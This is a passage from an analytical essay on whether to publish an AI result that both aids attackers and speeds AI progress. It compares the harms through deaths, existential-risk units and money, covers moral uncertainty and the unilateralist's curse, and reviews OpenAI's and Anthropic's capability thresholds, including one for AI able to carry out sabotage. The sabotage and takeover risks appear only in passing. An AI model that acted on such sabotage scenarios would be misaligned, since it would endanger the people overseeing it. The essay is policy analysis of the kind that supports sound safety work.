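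A safe AI's protection against other existential risks replaces that benefit, and is worth about 0.08 points a year in McAleese's comparison. Arriving 0.002 years sooner would reduce those risks by 1.6 in a million, which offsets most of the harm if r is 0.1 points and more than all of it if r is 0.01. The answer still depends on r, but the break-even value is now 0.08 points instead of 0.73.

Discounting the future changes the answer again. Millett and Snyder-Beattie find that discount rates of 1% to 5% a year reduce the benefits of preventing extinction by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. That shrinks the 32 billion years to between 320,000 and 32 million, a range that includes the 6 million gained by people alive now.

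One commenter on the microdooms post liked the unit because people can use it to compare today's choices even if they disagree about whether the future holds 10²⁰ or 10⁴⁰ people. Another replied that those people may also disagree about how long the dangerous period will last. Lowering the risk in one decade matters much more if that decade is the only dangerous one. The unit has a worse drawback for measuring misuse, because an epidemic that killed 100 million people would count as zero if civilisation recovered.

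### Putting a price on both harms

Governments usually compare different kinds of harm by converting them to money. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) does this for extinction caused by AI. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

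The same multiplication works for the long-task method. If r is 0.1 points, the timeline shift adds a 2 in a million risk of death for everyone, and avoiding it is worth $20 per person. Avoiding the misuse risk is worth 43 cents, and earlier arrival is worth up to $146. Acceleration is still 47 times as bad as misuse because every figure was multiplied by the same $10 million. These dollar values are American, and people in poorer countries would pay much less.

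Knowing what a risk costs doesn't tell us how much to spend on reducing it, since the money may achieve little. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which extinction either happens or doesn't. With no spending the risk is 1%, and half of it can't be removed at any price. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. People should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. If $s$ is the share of income spent on safety, this happens when

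$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{risk} \times \text{value of life}.$$

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones's deliberately low values are 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life. Their product is 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of GDP each year. Under his baseline assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, optimal spending is 29.5%.

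Jones then ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. Spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Spending falls to zero if the baseline risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if the money is only a fifth as effective. Effectiveness plays the same part in this model as r does in the reviewer's calculation, and it is just as much of a guess.

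She can't use Jones's findings to decide whether to delay a result, because in his model safety spending doesn't postpone AI and nobody dies waiting for it. In his August 2025 slides, he considers the benefits of AI separately, asking what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for 10% annual economic growth. If extra consumption quickly becomes less valuable as people get richer, the answer is 2% or less. If AI would also halve death rates, it is about 25%. So when harms are converted to money, too, the answer can depend on how many deaths AI would prevent. He also treats "bad actors" and an "alien intelligence" as two versions of one existential risk, so the model can't be used to judge which deserves more attention.

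A reviewer who answers to the public may have a reason to prefer measuring both harms in money or in deaths of people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, argue that the usual appeal to future generations would require reducing existential risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices, a policy no democratic government could adopt. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes.

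Money has a trap of its own, which *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* describes. A dollar figure for existential risk can answer three different questions, and the example gives a very different amount for each:

- What are the lives worth? At $10 million each, 16,400 expected deaths cost $164 billion.
- What would it cost to save as many lives through the best global health charities? At about $5,000 each, $82 million.
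- What would it cost to offset the added risk by paying for safety research? Perhaps $36,000 to $25 million.

The last range comes from the essay's estimate that the AI safety field has spent between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion for each 0.01 points of risk it has removed. The author based this on guesses about the field's size, cost and total effect. The author also doubts whether the total effect is positive, partly because people from the closely connected rationalist community helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

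All three questions are legitimate, but the reviewer has to ask the same one about both harms. If she valued the misuse deaths at $10 million each, or $3.5 billion in total, but valued the timeline shift at the cost of offsetting it, misuse would look at least 140 times worse than acceleration.

The three units give these figures for an r of 0.1 points:

| Unit | Misuse | Acceleration | Benefit of earlier arrival, at most |
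|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among living people | 350 | 16,400 | 120,000 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe | 0.025 in a million | 2 in a million | 1.6 in a million |
| Money, at $10 million per life | $3.5 billion | $164 billion | $1.2 trillion |

Deaths among living people seem the best unit for most reviewers to start with, because counting them doesn't require guessing how often epidemics end in extinction or putting a price on a life. A reviewer who cares about future generations should also work out the second row, because it can reverse her conclusion. Money is most useful for harms that rarely kill, such as network break-ins.

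### Medians, means and the chance of being wrong

Both estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose the reviewer treats 350 and 16,400 as medians and her uncertainty about each as lognormal, so that the logarithm of each figure follows a bell curve. The standard deviation is 1 order of magnitude for misuse and 1.2 for acceleration. She is then about 68% sure that the misuse figure lies between 35 and 3,500, and equally sure that the acceleration figure lies between about 1,000 and 260,000.

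These ranges overlap, so misuse might be the larger harm after all. The medians differ by a factor of 47, or 1.67 orders of magnitude. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares:

$$\frac{\log_{10}(16{,}400/350)}{\sqrt{1^2+1.2^2}} = \frac{1.67}{1.56} = 1.07.$$

The acceleration estimate is therefore 1.07 standard deviations above the misuse estimate, which under a normal distribution gives an 86% probability that acceleration is the larger harm. The true probability is probably a little higher, because some of the error comes from the lead, which moves both estimates in the same direction.

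The means are much higher than the medians. For a lognormal curve with a standard deviation of σ orders of magnitude,

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{(\sigma \ln 10)^2/2}.$$

This multiplies the misuse figure by 14 and the acceleration figure by 45, giving means of about 5,000 and 750,000. The acceleration figure is now 150 times the misuse figure, up from 47 times, only because the reviewer is less sure about acceleration.

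The microdooms post has a simpler example of the same gap. It assumes that 350 safety researchers together lower existential risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The median researcher then averts 31 microdooms, but the mean is 286, which is more than the researcher at the 90th percentile averts. The median is the right figure for what a typical researcher achieves, but a funder paying for all 350 should use the mean, because 350 times the median would miss most of the total.

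For the long-task method, a reviewer who used the median estimate of deaths from acceleration would publish, while one who used the mean would withhold. The median is 16,400, far below the 120,000 deaths that earlier arrival might prevent, but the mean is 750,000. There is about a 76% chance that acceleration would cause fewer than 120,000 deaths, but in the other 24% of cases it could cause millions.

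This comparison is slightly biased against publication, because a longer timeline shift would increase the benefits as well as the harm. If errors in the shift and in r are unrelated, the sign of the expected net effect depends only on whether the mean of r is above the break-even of 0.73 points. With a median of 0.1 points and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the mean of r is 1.4 points, so the reviewer who goes by means still withholds.

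About half of that 1.4-point mean comes from the top 1% of cases, in which each lost year adds more than 21 points of risk. If the reviewer ruled those cases out, the mean would fall to about 0.73 points, almost exactly the break-even value. Her decision therefore depends on whether she believes there is a 1% chance that a lost year adds that much risk.

Extreme values of r aren't absurd under the right conditions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that first puts all its computing into safety research and then follows its original development plan up to a year late. In one scenario, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. The reduction comes from the safety research done during the delay, and withholding the long-task method wouldn't make any laboratory use its computing that way. The reviewer therefore has good reason to give extreme values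 of r less weight than the lognormal curve does.

The usual argument for means is that they give the right total over many decisions, since a few very harmful results make up for many harmless ones. This works well for errors that differ from paper to paper and so average out, such as errors about how much a particular method helps attackers. It works badly for r, because r is the same for every paper published at about the same time, and a reviewer who is wrong about it will be wrong about all of them. The mean is still the right quantity for someone who wants to minimise expected deaths, but her decisions will depend heavily on a few extreme cases. A commenter on the microdooms post cited a 2011 argument by Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, that people can't take expected value estimates literally even when they are unbiased.

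### Which number to improve first

An estimate is worth improving if a better one could change the decision. A reviewer who decides by comparing means would gain nothing here from a perfect misuse estimate, because she would withhold the method even if it were useless to attackers. There is about an 80% chance that r is low enough for publication to save lives on balance, and a perfect estimate of r would let her publish in those cases and withhold in the rest. With the timeline shift held at 17.5 hours, this would save about 75,000 more lives on average than always withholding.

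Nobody can give her that estimate. Gan points out that no one has measured how much safety research reduces risk, and bases the model's numbers on a forecasting group's judgements. Gan also reports the risk of catastrophe and the cost to AI companies' customers without converting one into the other. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make a similar point about epidemics. When estimates may be wrong by several orders of magnitude, they recommend funding research on the risks before spending large sums on reducing them.

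A more precise estimate of the speed-up wouldn't help her judge whether earlier arrival does more harm than good, because changing the estimate changes the harm and the benefit in the same proportion. The most useful thing she can find out is probably whether the leading companies already use the method. If they do, the timeline shift and its benefits almost disappear, and the 350 misuse deaths, which were small by comparison, become the main consideration.

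## Deciding when reviewers cannot agree on an exchange rate

The long-task method does five times as much harm through acceleration as through misuse at an exchange rate of 2,250 misuse deaths per day, and 470 times as much at 225,000. Reviewers on the same panel may accept either rate or refuse to name one. Those who refuse usually argue that the two harms can't be compared, that a speculative risk to everyone will always outweigh measurable deaths, that helping a killer is a special kind of wrong, or that the answer depends on a disputed moral theory. These objections have good replies, but the replies don't produce an agreed rate, so a panel may still need a way to decide without one.

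### Harms that may not be comparable

Suppose a reviewer compares 350 expected misuse deaths with losing 17.5 hours before transformative AI and, after thinking it over, can't say which is worse. If the two were equally bad, 340 deaths would be better than losing the 17.5 hours, because 340 deaths is better than 350. But most people who couldn't choose before would still be unable to choose if the number fell to 340. So the two harms weren't equal, and neither was worse.

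Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz, who used a version of it in the 1980s, concluded that some options are incomparable, meaning that they have no rational ranking and choosing either is not a mistake. Ruth Chang thinks they can instead be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which would make them comparable. One of her arguments is that a small change shouldn't make comparable options incomparable. Anyone who thinks lost time is harmful would rather add one expected misuse death than lose ten years of preparation. If we then add deaths one at a time, it is hard to believe that a single extra death could make the two harms incomparable.

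Another explanation is that the reviewer doesn't know enough. Someone who can't tell which of two jars holds more beans still can't tell after one bean is removed, though one jar may well hold more. Similarly, the reviewer doesn't know r, the existential risk added by each lost year, and a change of ten deaths is tiny compared with that uncertainty. If she knew that r was 0.1 percentage points, she would be comparing a 1 in 4,000 chance of an epidemic that kills 1.4 million people with a 1 in 500,000 chance that everyone dies. Both harms would then be measured in deaths, which removes much of the difficulty. She would still have to compare deaths with the loss of future generations, and Raz may be right about that comparison.

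A panel that declines to compare the harms also risks contradicting itself. Suppose it has to choose between two versions of each of two papers:

| | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 100 misuse deaths | 1 day lost |
| Paper B | 50 misuse deaths | 2 days lost |

If the panel accepts 100 deaths to avoid losing one day for paper A, then accepts losing two days to avoid 50 deaths for paper B, the total is 100 deaths and two lost days. The opposite choices would lead to 50 deaths and one lost day, which is better on both counts. No exchange rate justifies both of the panel's choices, because the first makes sense only if a day is worth at least 100 deaths and the second only if a day is worth at most 25. Writing down even a rough exchange rate in advance would prevent the mistake.

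### A speculative risk to everyone

With 8.2 billion lives at stake, even a tiny probability of extinction produces a large number of expected deaths. A reviewer who decides by expected deaths may find that no realistic misuse estimate can change her decisions, and that they rest on the part of the calculation with the least evidence. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

She could ignore any probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million. At an r of 0.1 points, the long-task method adds a 2 in a million chance of catastrophe, so she would count it. At 0.01 points, it adds 0.2 in a million, so she would ignore it. But at the higher value, she could get around the rule by publishing the method as three papers, each adding about 0.7 in a million. And if a hundred teams each added 0.2 in a million, they would all ignore the risk, though together they had added a 1 in 50,000 chance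 that everyone dies.

The probability is small mainly because one paper is a small part of a large field. People who put the risk from AI at 1% or 10% don't think the danger is remote, and it is normal to care about a small share of a serious risk. Misuse can't be measured directly either, because nobody has ever carried out the kind of attack behind the 350 expected deaths.

The acceleration estimate is harder to check than the misuse estimate, which is a better reason for discounting it. At an r of 0.1 points, the reviewer would have to discount acceleration deaths 47-fold before misuse deaths mattered as much. But the estimate that earlier arrival might save 120,000 lives depends on the same timeline shift and on a guess that AI will end death, so if she discounts the acceleration deaths as speculative, she should discount this benefit too.

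### Helping someone kill

Many people think it is worse to help a murderer than to contribute to an accident that kills as many people. An attacker who uses the long-task method would be using the reviewer's work to kill deliberately, whereas any deaths from a lost day would be unintended.

The difference is smaller than it appears, because in both cases the reviewer's decision leads to harm only through other people's choices. An attacker has to decide to attack, and AI companies have to decide to build dangerous systems before they know how to make them safe. The reviewer intends neither. She also knows of no particular attacker, so she is more like a kitchen shop owner who knows that a few of the thousands of knives she sells will be used to hurt people than like someone who sells a knife to a man who has announced a murder.

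Someone who still thinks helping a killer is worse can give misuse deaths extra weight. If each one counted as ten, misuse would be the larger harm for the long-task method only when r is 0.01 points, the lowest of the three values.

A reviewer may instead object that helping killers is forbidden, whatever the numbers. An absolute ban is very hard to apply to risks. Nearly every useful result in chemistry or computing has some chance of helping an attacker, so a reviewer who accepted no risk would approve almost nothing. She has to set a maximum acceptable risk instead of banning all risk.

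### Disputed moral theories

Publishing the long-task method does more good than harm if r is below 0.73 points on a person-affecting view, or below about 0.08 points if future generations count. A reviewer who picks one exchange rate is therefore taking a side on whether future generations count.

She can instead calculate the answer under each theory and see whether they differ. This table gives each view's verdict on full publication, with the largest benefits that earlier arrival might bring:

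| r | Only living people count | Future generations count | Never help a killer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| 0.1 points | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |
| 0.01 points | Publish | Publish | Withhold |

The theories in the first two columns disagree only if r is between about 0.08 and 0.73 points. Outside that range, two reviewers who hold these theories would reach the same decision if they accepted the same r, so any disagreement between them may really be about r. Unfortunately, estimates inside the range are not unusual. The middle value in the example falls there, and anyone who puts the risk from AI at 10% and thinks a year's work removes between a hundredth and a fourteenth of it would also get an estimate in the range.

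### Choosing what is best at every plausible exchange rate

Reviewers who can't agree on one exchange rate may agree on a range, and can then look for an option that is best at every rate in that range.

Suppose another method would add 360 misuse deaths but shift timelines by only 10 hours. That is ten more deaths and 7.5 fewer hours than the long-task method, so it is less harmful at any exchange rate above 32 deaths per day. Everyone on the panel thinks the true rate is at least 2,250, so they can rank the two methods without agreeing on an exact rate. If the other method added 10,000 deaths instead, it would be less harmful only at rates above about 31,000. That is inside the panel's range, so the rule can't rank the two methods.

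The rule can also improve a paper. Suppose the draft on the long-task method includes a demonstration of an agent breaking into a hospital's network. If defenders and safety researchers would learn nothing they need from the demonstration, the team can cut it. This lowers the misuse hazard without affecting the timeline, so no reviewer has a reason to object, whatever exchange rate they use.

Deciding whether to publish at all is harder. If the panel counts only the two harms, withholding is best at every exchange rate, for this result and for any other that carries any hazard, so the panel has to count benefits too. Once it does, the effect of AI arriving a day earlier ranges from a net loss of about 60,000 lives, when r is 1 point, to a net gain of about 160,000, when r is 0.01 points. The best choice therefore changes from withholding to publishing as r falls across that range.

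Waiting three months doesn't resolve the disagreement. It halves the misuse deaths, the timeline shift and the benefits, so its value is always midway between those of publishing and withholding. A reviewer who knew the exchange rate r would never choose to wait unless she expected to learn something in those three months, such as whether the leading companies already use the method.

The rule also gives a great deal of power to whoever has the most extreme view. One member who insists that r could be 5 points, or zero, can prevent the panel from reaching an answer. The others can call that view implausible, but then they are arguing about the exchange rate again. If the panel can't reach an answer, the result is still either published or withheld, so the rule favours whichever of these is the default.

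### Setting a separate ceiling for each hazard

With separate limits on expected misuse deaths and on days of timeline shift, nobody has to compare the two. Biosecurity and computer security experts estimate the deaths, people who study AI progress estimate the shift, and the panel withholds any result that exceeds either limit.

If the ceilings are 500 expected misuse deaths and a one-day shift in AI timelines, the team may publish the long-task method, which adds 350 expected deaths and shifts timelines by 17.5 hours. If the misuse ceiling were 100 deaths, the team would have to wait. Publishing adds just under two expected deaths for each day before other groups would find the method, so the expected deaths would fall below 100 once those groups were within 52 days of finding it, about 130 days from now.

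Ceilings leave out benefits. A result that would add 600 misuse deaths but help vaccine developers prevent 5,000 deaths would fail, while a useless one that added 400 would pass. Ceilings also limit each harm separately, so a result just below both limits passes however bad the two harms are together. At an exchange rate of 22,500 deaths per day, a result that adds 499 misuse deaths and 23 hours does as much harm as about 22,000 misuse deaths. The panel would let the team publish it but would block a result that added 501 deaths and no hours.

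The disagreement about exchange rates recurs when the panel chooses the limits. Setting ceilings of 500 deaths and one day of acceleration implies that those two harms are equally intolerable. A member who thinks a day is as bad as 22,500 deaths will find the acceleration ceiling 45 times too lenient, or the misuse ceiling 45 times too strict.

Small harms can add up too. A hundred results like the long-task method would each pass, even though together they would shift AI timelines by 73 days. A yearly limit for the whole field would prevent this, but no institution has the authority to enforce one.

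### Giving each moral theory a share of the decision

When reviewers disagree about ethics, or one reviewer is unsure, they can give each moral theory weight in the decision in proportion to their confidence in it. Bostrom and Ord suggest imagining a parliament in which each theory's delegates bargain before they vote.

Suppose r is 0.1 points and the panel gives the person-affecting view 40%, the view that counts future generations 35%, and the rule against helping killers 25%. In a simple vote, the long-task method loses 60 to 40.

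This ignores how much each theory has at stake. The person-affecting delegates think withholding the method could lead to 104,000 deaths. The delegates who count future generations think publishing adds 2 in a million to the chance of catastrophe and removes 1.6 in a million, a net increase of 0.4 in a million, so they are only mildly opposed. If the delegates could bargain, those mild opponents might let the method through in return for votes against a later result that worries them more. The delegates who oppose helping killers might ask the team to remove whatever is most useful to attackers. But trading votes requires a series of decisions, which a journal that sees one such paper a year doesn't have.

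Reviewers could avoid the need for trades by weighting each theory by the size of the stakes, but one theory then dominates the decision. Publication is a net loss of nearly 7 billion years of life under the future-generations view, using Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the life that extinction would destroy, and a gain of about 5 million under the person-affecting view. A reviewer who gave the future-generations view only 1% of the weight would still withhold the method. Giving theories fixed shares of the decision is meant to prevent this, but it ignores real differences in how much is at stake.

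The shares themselves are also hard to justify. Nobody has a method for showing that the person-affecting view deserves 40% rather than 30%, and in this example a panel that gave it 51% would reverse the vote. Reviewers also shouldn't use shares to settle disagreements about r. If one reviewer thinks r is 1 point and another thinks it is 0.01, they disagree about a fact and should compare their evidence before voting.

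### The ceilings that OpenAI and Anthropic use

Leading AI companies have mostly chosen separate ceilings, though for models rather than papers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI requires safeguards against the associated risk before it releases a model that reaches High. For Critical capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified them.

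Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems in positions where they could carry out sabotage, and automated research. It has none for cyberattacks. The thresholds closest to the two hazards are:

| | Weapons or cyber misuse | AI that speeds up AI research |
|---|---|---|
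| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats; removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or makes one without human help; finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a stated goal | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
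| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could be catastrophic; separately, replaces the rare experts needed to develop novel ones | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |

Anthropic's definition of the doubling requires the company to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. It compares this with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, and that progress would speed up even more if the trend continued. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how long the doubling must last, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold requires its fivefold speed to continue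 "sustainably for several months".

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a field in which computing and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for combined growth of 9×. At double the rate, combined growth would be 81×, because the second year's ninefold gain multiplies the first. Anthropic adds that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity. The roughly fourfold productivity gain from AI that its staff estimated therefore doesn't meet the threshold by itself.

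We can turn these thresholds into lost time. A developer that works at double speed for a year gets a year ahead of where it would have been. One that works at five times its normal speed gets a year ahead in three months. The long-task method has a much smaller effect. It makes the field 0.4% faster, so doubling the field's pace would take about 174 such results, each multiplying the pace by 1.004. A reviewer can't use a threshold for a developer's overall pace to decide which of those results to withhold.

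The companies also treat acceleration differently from misuse. At OpenAI's High threshold, a model that could help novices make biological weapons needs safeguards against both misuse and theft, while a model that speeds up AI research needs only those against theft. OpenAI describes the High threshold for AI research as a warning that it must prepare for the Critical one. Anthropic's plans for automated research include stronger security, detailed logs of all important AI development work, and outside review, none of which directly limits the pace. Both companies worry mainly that fast progress would produce other dangers before anyone could deal with them, and they assign no value to the lost time itself.

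Neither framework converts one hazard into the other. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. These two thresholds are roughly consistent with the usual American value of a life, since 10,000 deaths at $10 million each come to $100 billion. OpenAI gives no equivalent in days of change to AI timelines.

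### Ceilings that move

Anthropic has changed its thresholds several times. In March 2025, it added one for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes and split its AI research threshold into two, one for AI that could fully automate entry-level research and one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The current policy has a single AI research threshold again.

OpenAI was also rewriting its framework by August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds, many dating from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September, however, OpenAI still used the 2025 conditions for Critical cyber capability to assess its Astra model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about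 20%. That computing isn't available for research, so a safeguard against one hazard may also reduce the other.

A ceiling can also depend on what rivals do. When OpenAI adopted the 2025 framework, Fortune (2025) reported that the company could release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The reasoning is the same as for the counterfactual lead. But two companies can each use the other's releases to justify their own, and the ceiling then rises to whatever risk the less careful company accepts.

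Anthropic now says explicitly that it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone, because if it paused and others didn't, less careful companies might set the pace. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.

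Anthropic also considers benefits. Every three to six months, it publishes a report that must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and why. If the explanation depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and a separate trust must approve it as well as the chief executive. Weighing benefits addresses one of the main weaknesses of ceilings, but nobody has to express the judgement in numbers. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

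### The unilateralist's curse

Reviewers in different organisations often hold similar results, and any one of them can publish. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the problem this creates the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten groups have each found the same harmful result, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group publishes is

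$$1 - 0.9^{10} = 65\%.$$

The most optimistic group decides for everyone, even if all ten are careful and well-meaning. If they published only when at least six of the ten agreed, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 1 in 7,000. The real improvement would be smaller, because people in the same field read the same arguments and tend to make the same mistakes. If any single group can veto publication, the opposite problem arises, and the most pessimistic group blocks results that the others correctly think are safe.

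In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid the curse before funding similar research. She wanted to pay for better measurements of what language models and systems built from them could do in the real world. She expected the work to shorten timelines, because it might reveal commercial uses, attract investment and help developers improve their systems faster, but she thought the benefits were larger. Better measurements could convince people that powerful AI might come soon, and companies or governments could require stronger precautions as capabilities grew.

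Cotra sent her plans to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI, and asked whether the funding would do more good than harm. She tried to include academics, policy specialists, staff at AI companies and people from more pessimistic groups. Thirty replied:

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
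| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Twenty-five of the 30 were on the positive side, and 29 would not have voted to stop the funding. Their first instincts were less favourable, with only 16 positive and 11 torn. Twenty-five rated their views as fairly or very independent of other people's.

Four people allowed Cotra to publish their reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo was positive, though he saw about a 50% chance that she had something better to do with her time. Jonathan Uesato was confident about the plan and even more confident about tests for dangerous capabilities, which he thought would do less to advance AI. Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on the details. He was against paying $5 million to train advanced models on a wide range of games and probably in favour of smaller projects costing under $1 million.

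Nate Soares answered "no idea". He feared that tests would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. He also doubted that anyone had a workable plan for what to do once tests showed that AI had become dangerous. If he is right, the acceleration brings little benefit in return, because better measurements help mainly by leading people to act on them. One reader asked Cotra how she would answer this point and Habryka's general view that slowing AI down is good.

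Another commenter said an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, she had chosen the respondents herself, and she began her request by saying she wanted to launch the programme. The survey wasn't anonymous either, so someone who hoped for a grant might have hesitated to tell her that her plan was harmful.

These are more serious problems than the missing replies. Even if all 17 people who didn't answer were opposed, the count would be 25 in favour and 18 against, with 4 unsure. But nobody can calculate how many of the 25 would have answered differently to a stranger. Everyone surveyed also worked on existential risk, so the result is weak evidence of how people who mainly fear misuse, or who want AI sooner, would have judged the plan.

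Cotra didn't ask for an exchange rate or an estimate of the timeline shift. People with very different values for both could give the same answer, so a survey is useful when a panel can't agree on numbers. A funding plan is fairly safe to circulate, but the reviewer of the long-task method would find a survey harder to run because a training recipe isn't safe to share. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, as Conjecture assumes, there is only a 9% chance that all 47 would keep this one. She could describe the method's effects without explaining how it works, but that would still tell 47 people that it exists.

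### The US assessment of gain-of-function research

The US government faced a similar problem with experiments that make viruses more transmissible or more deadly, known as gain-of-function research. Scientists hoped the work would help them recognise dangerous strains in nature and develop vaccines. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape from a laboratory or that terrorists might use the research to make one. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses and asked for a formal assessment of the risks and benefits.

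Researchers already disagreed widely about the risk from accidents alone. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths from a year's work on such a virus in one laboratory. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory did this kind of work, estimated that an accident would spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific carried out the assessment for the National Institutes of Health in 2015 and 2016, using a different method for each part. It quantified the risk of accidents, mostly by comparing altered viruses with natural ones, because the data on laboratory accidents were too poor for reliable absolute figures. It assessed theft and deliberate misuse using both numbers and expert judgement. It described the benefits in words and asked whether other kinds of research could provide them. Gryphon didn't combine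 the three parts into a single score.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a government advisory panel, did the weighing and reported in May 2016. It concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight. This was work expected to produce a virus that was both highly transmissible and highly deadly. For those studies, the board recommended that funders check whether a safer experiment could answer the same question and whether the potential benefits justified the risks. It also said some studies should not go ahead.

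The board's recommendations combine two of the rules above without using an exchange rate. The definition of dangerous research sets a threshold, and research that crosses it gets closer review instead of a ban. The board also recommends looking for a safer experiment, which would be better at any exchange rate if it provided the same benefits. Sometimes no safer experiment exists, and the funder then has to judge whether the benefits are large enough. The board gave no formula for this, so two funders could follow its advice and reach opposite decisions.

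A panel could treat the long-task method in the same way. It would first ask whether the method is hazardous enough to need special review, and then whether safety researchers would learn as much from the measurements alone as from the full recipe. If so, the panel could withhold the recipe without agreeing on r, provided no member thinks that earlier arrival is itself a benefit. If safety researchers need the recipe to train agents of their own, the panel would still have to weigh what they would learn against 350 expected deaths and 17.5 hours.

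## Results that carry both hazards

At an r of 0.1 percentage points, the 17.5 hours lost by publishing the long-task method are as bad as 16,400 deaths. Adding the 350 misuse deaths brings the total harm to the equivalent of 16,750 deaths, which is too high if some deaths appear in both figures. The two figures are also likely to be wrong in the same direction, and their sum leaves out the possibility that an attack would slow AI development.

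### Counting the same deaths twice

An attacker could use the long-task method itself to help cause an epidemic, or developers could use it to build better models sooner and an attacker could use one of those. A biosecurity expert estimating the deaths that publication would add might reasonably count both, but r already covers any epidemic that becomes an existential catastrophe because better models arrived before people were ready for them.

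If a fifth of the existential risk from AI comes from engineered epidemics, about 3,300 of the 16,400 acceleration deaths are from epidemics. If the expert also counts these as misuse deaths, the misuse estimate rises from 350 to about 3,600, although nobody has found a new danger.

The simplest way to avoid this is to sort deaths by cause. Misuse covers deaths caused by people who use the method itself before another group would have published it, and acceleration covers deaths that result from later systems arriving sooner. This leaves a small gap, because r doesn't include epidemics that humanity survives. If later models add 12,000 deaths a year, as in Righetti's scenario, getting them 0.002 years sooner adds 24 deaths, which the reviewer can include or ignore.

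The two groups of victims also overlap slightly. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, about 35 of the 350 people killed through misuse would have died in that catastrophe anyway, so they lose a few years of life instead of decades.

### One guess behind both estimates

Both estimates depend on how well the method works outside the team's tests. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it does nothing there and a 50% chance that it works twice as well as the reviewer assumed. The averages are still 350 deaths and 17.5 hours, but the actual result will be either no harm or 700 expected deaths and 35 hours.

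A panel with separate ceilings of 500 misuse deaths and a one-day shift in AI timelines would approve the method on its averages, even though there is a 50% chance that the method exceeds both. The team could find out whether it does by repeating the experiment on another model before publishing. Getting that answer is a better reason for a short delay than any benefit of publishing later.

If the errors in the two estimates are correlated, the panel can be more certain about which harm is larger but less certain about the total. When the reviewer treated her errors as independent, she got an 86% probability that acceleration was the larger harm. With a correlation of 0.5, that probability rises to about 93%, and the chance that both estimates are at least ten times too low rises from about 3% to about 7%.

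### When an attack slows the field

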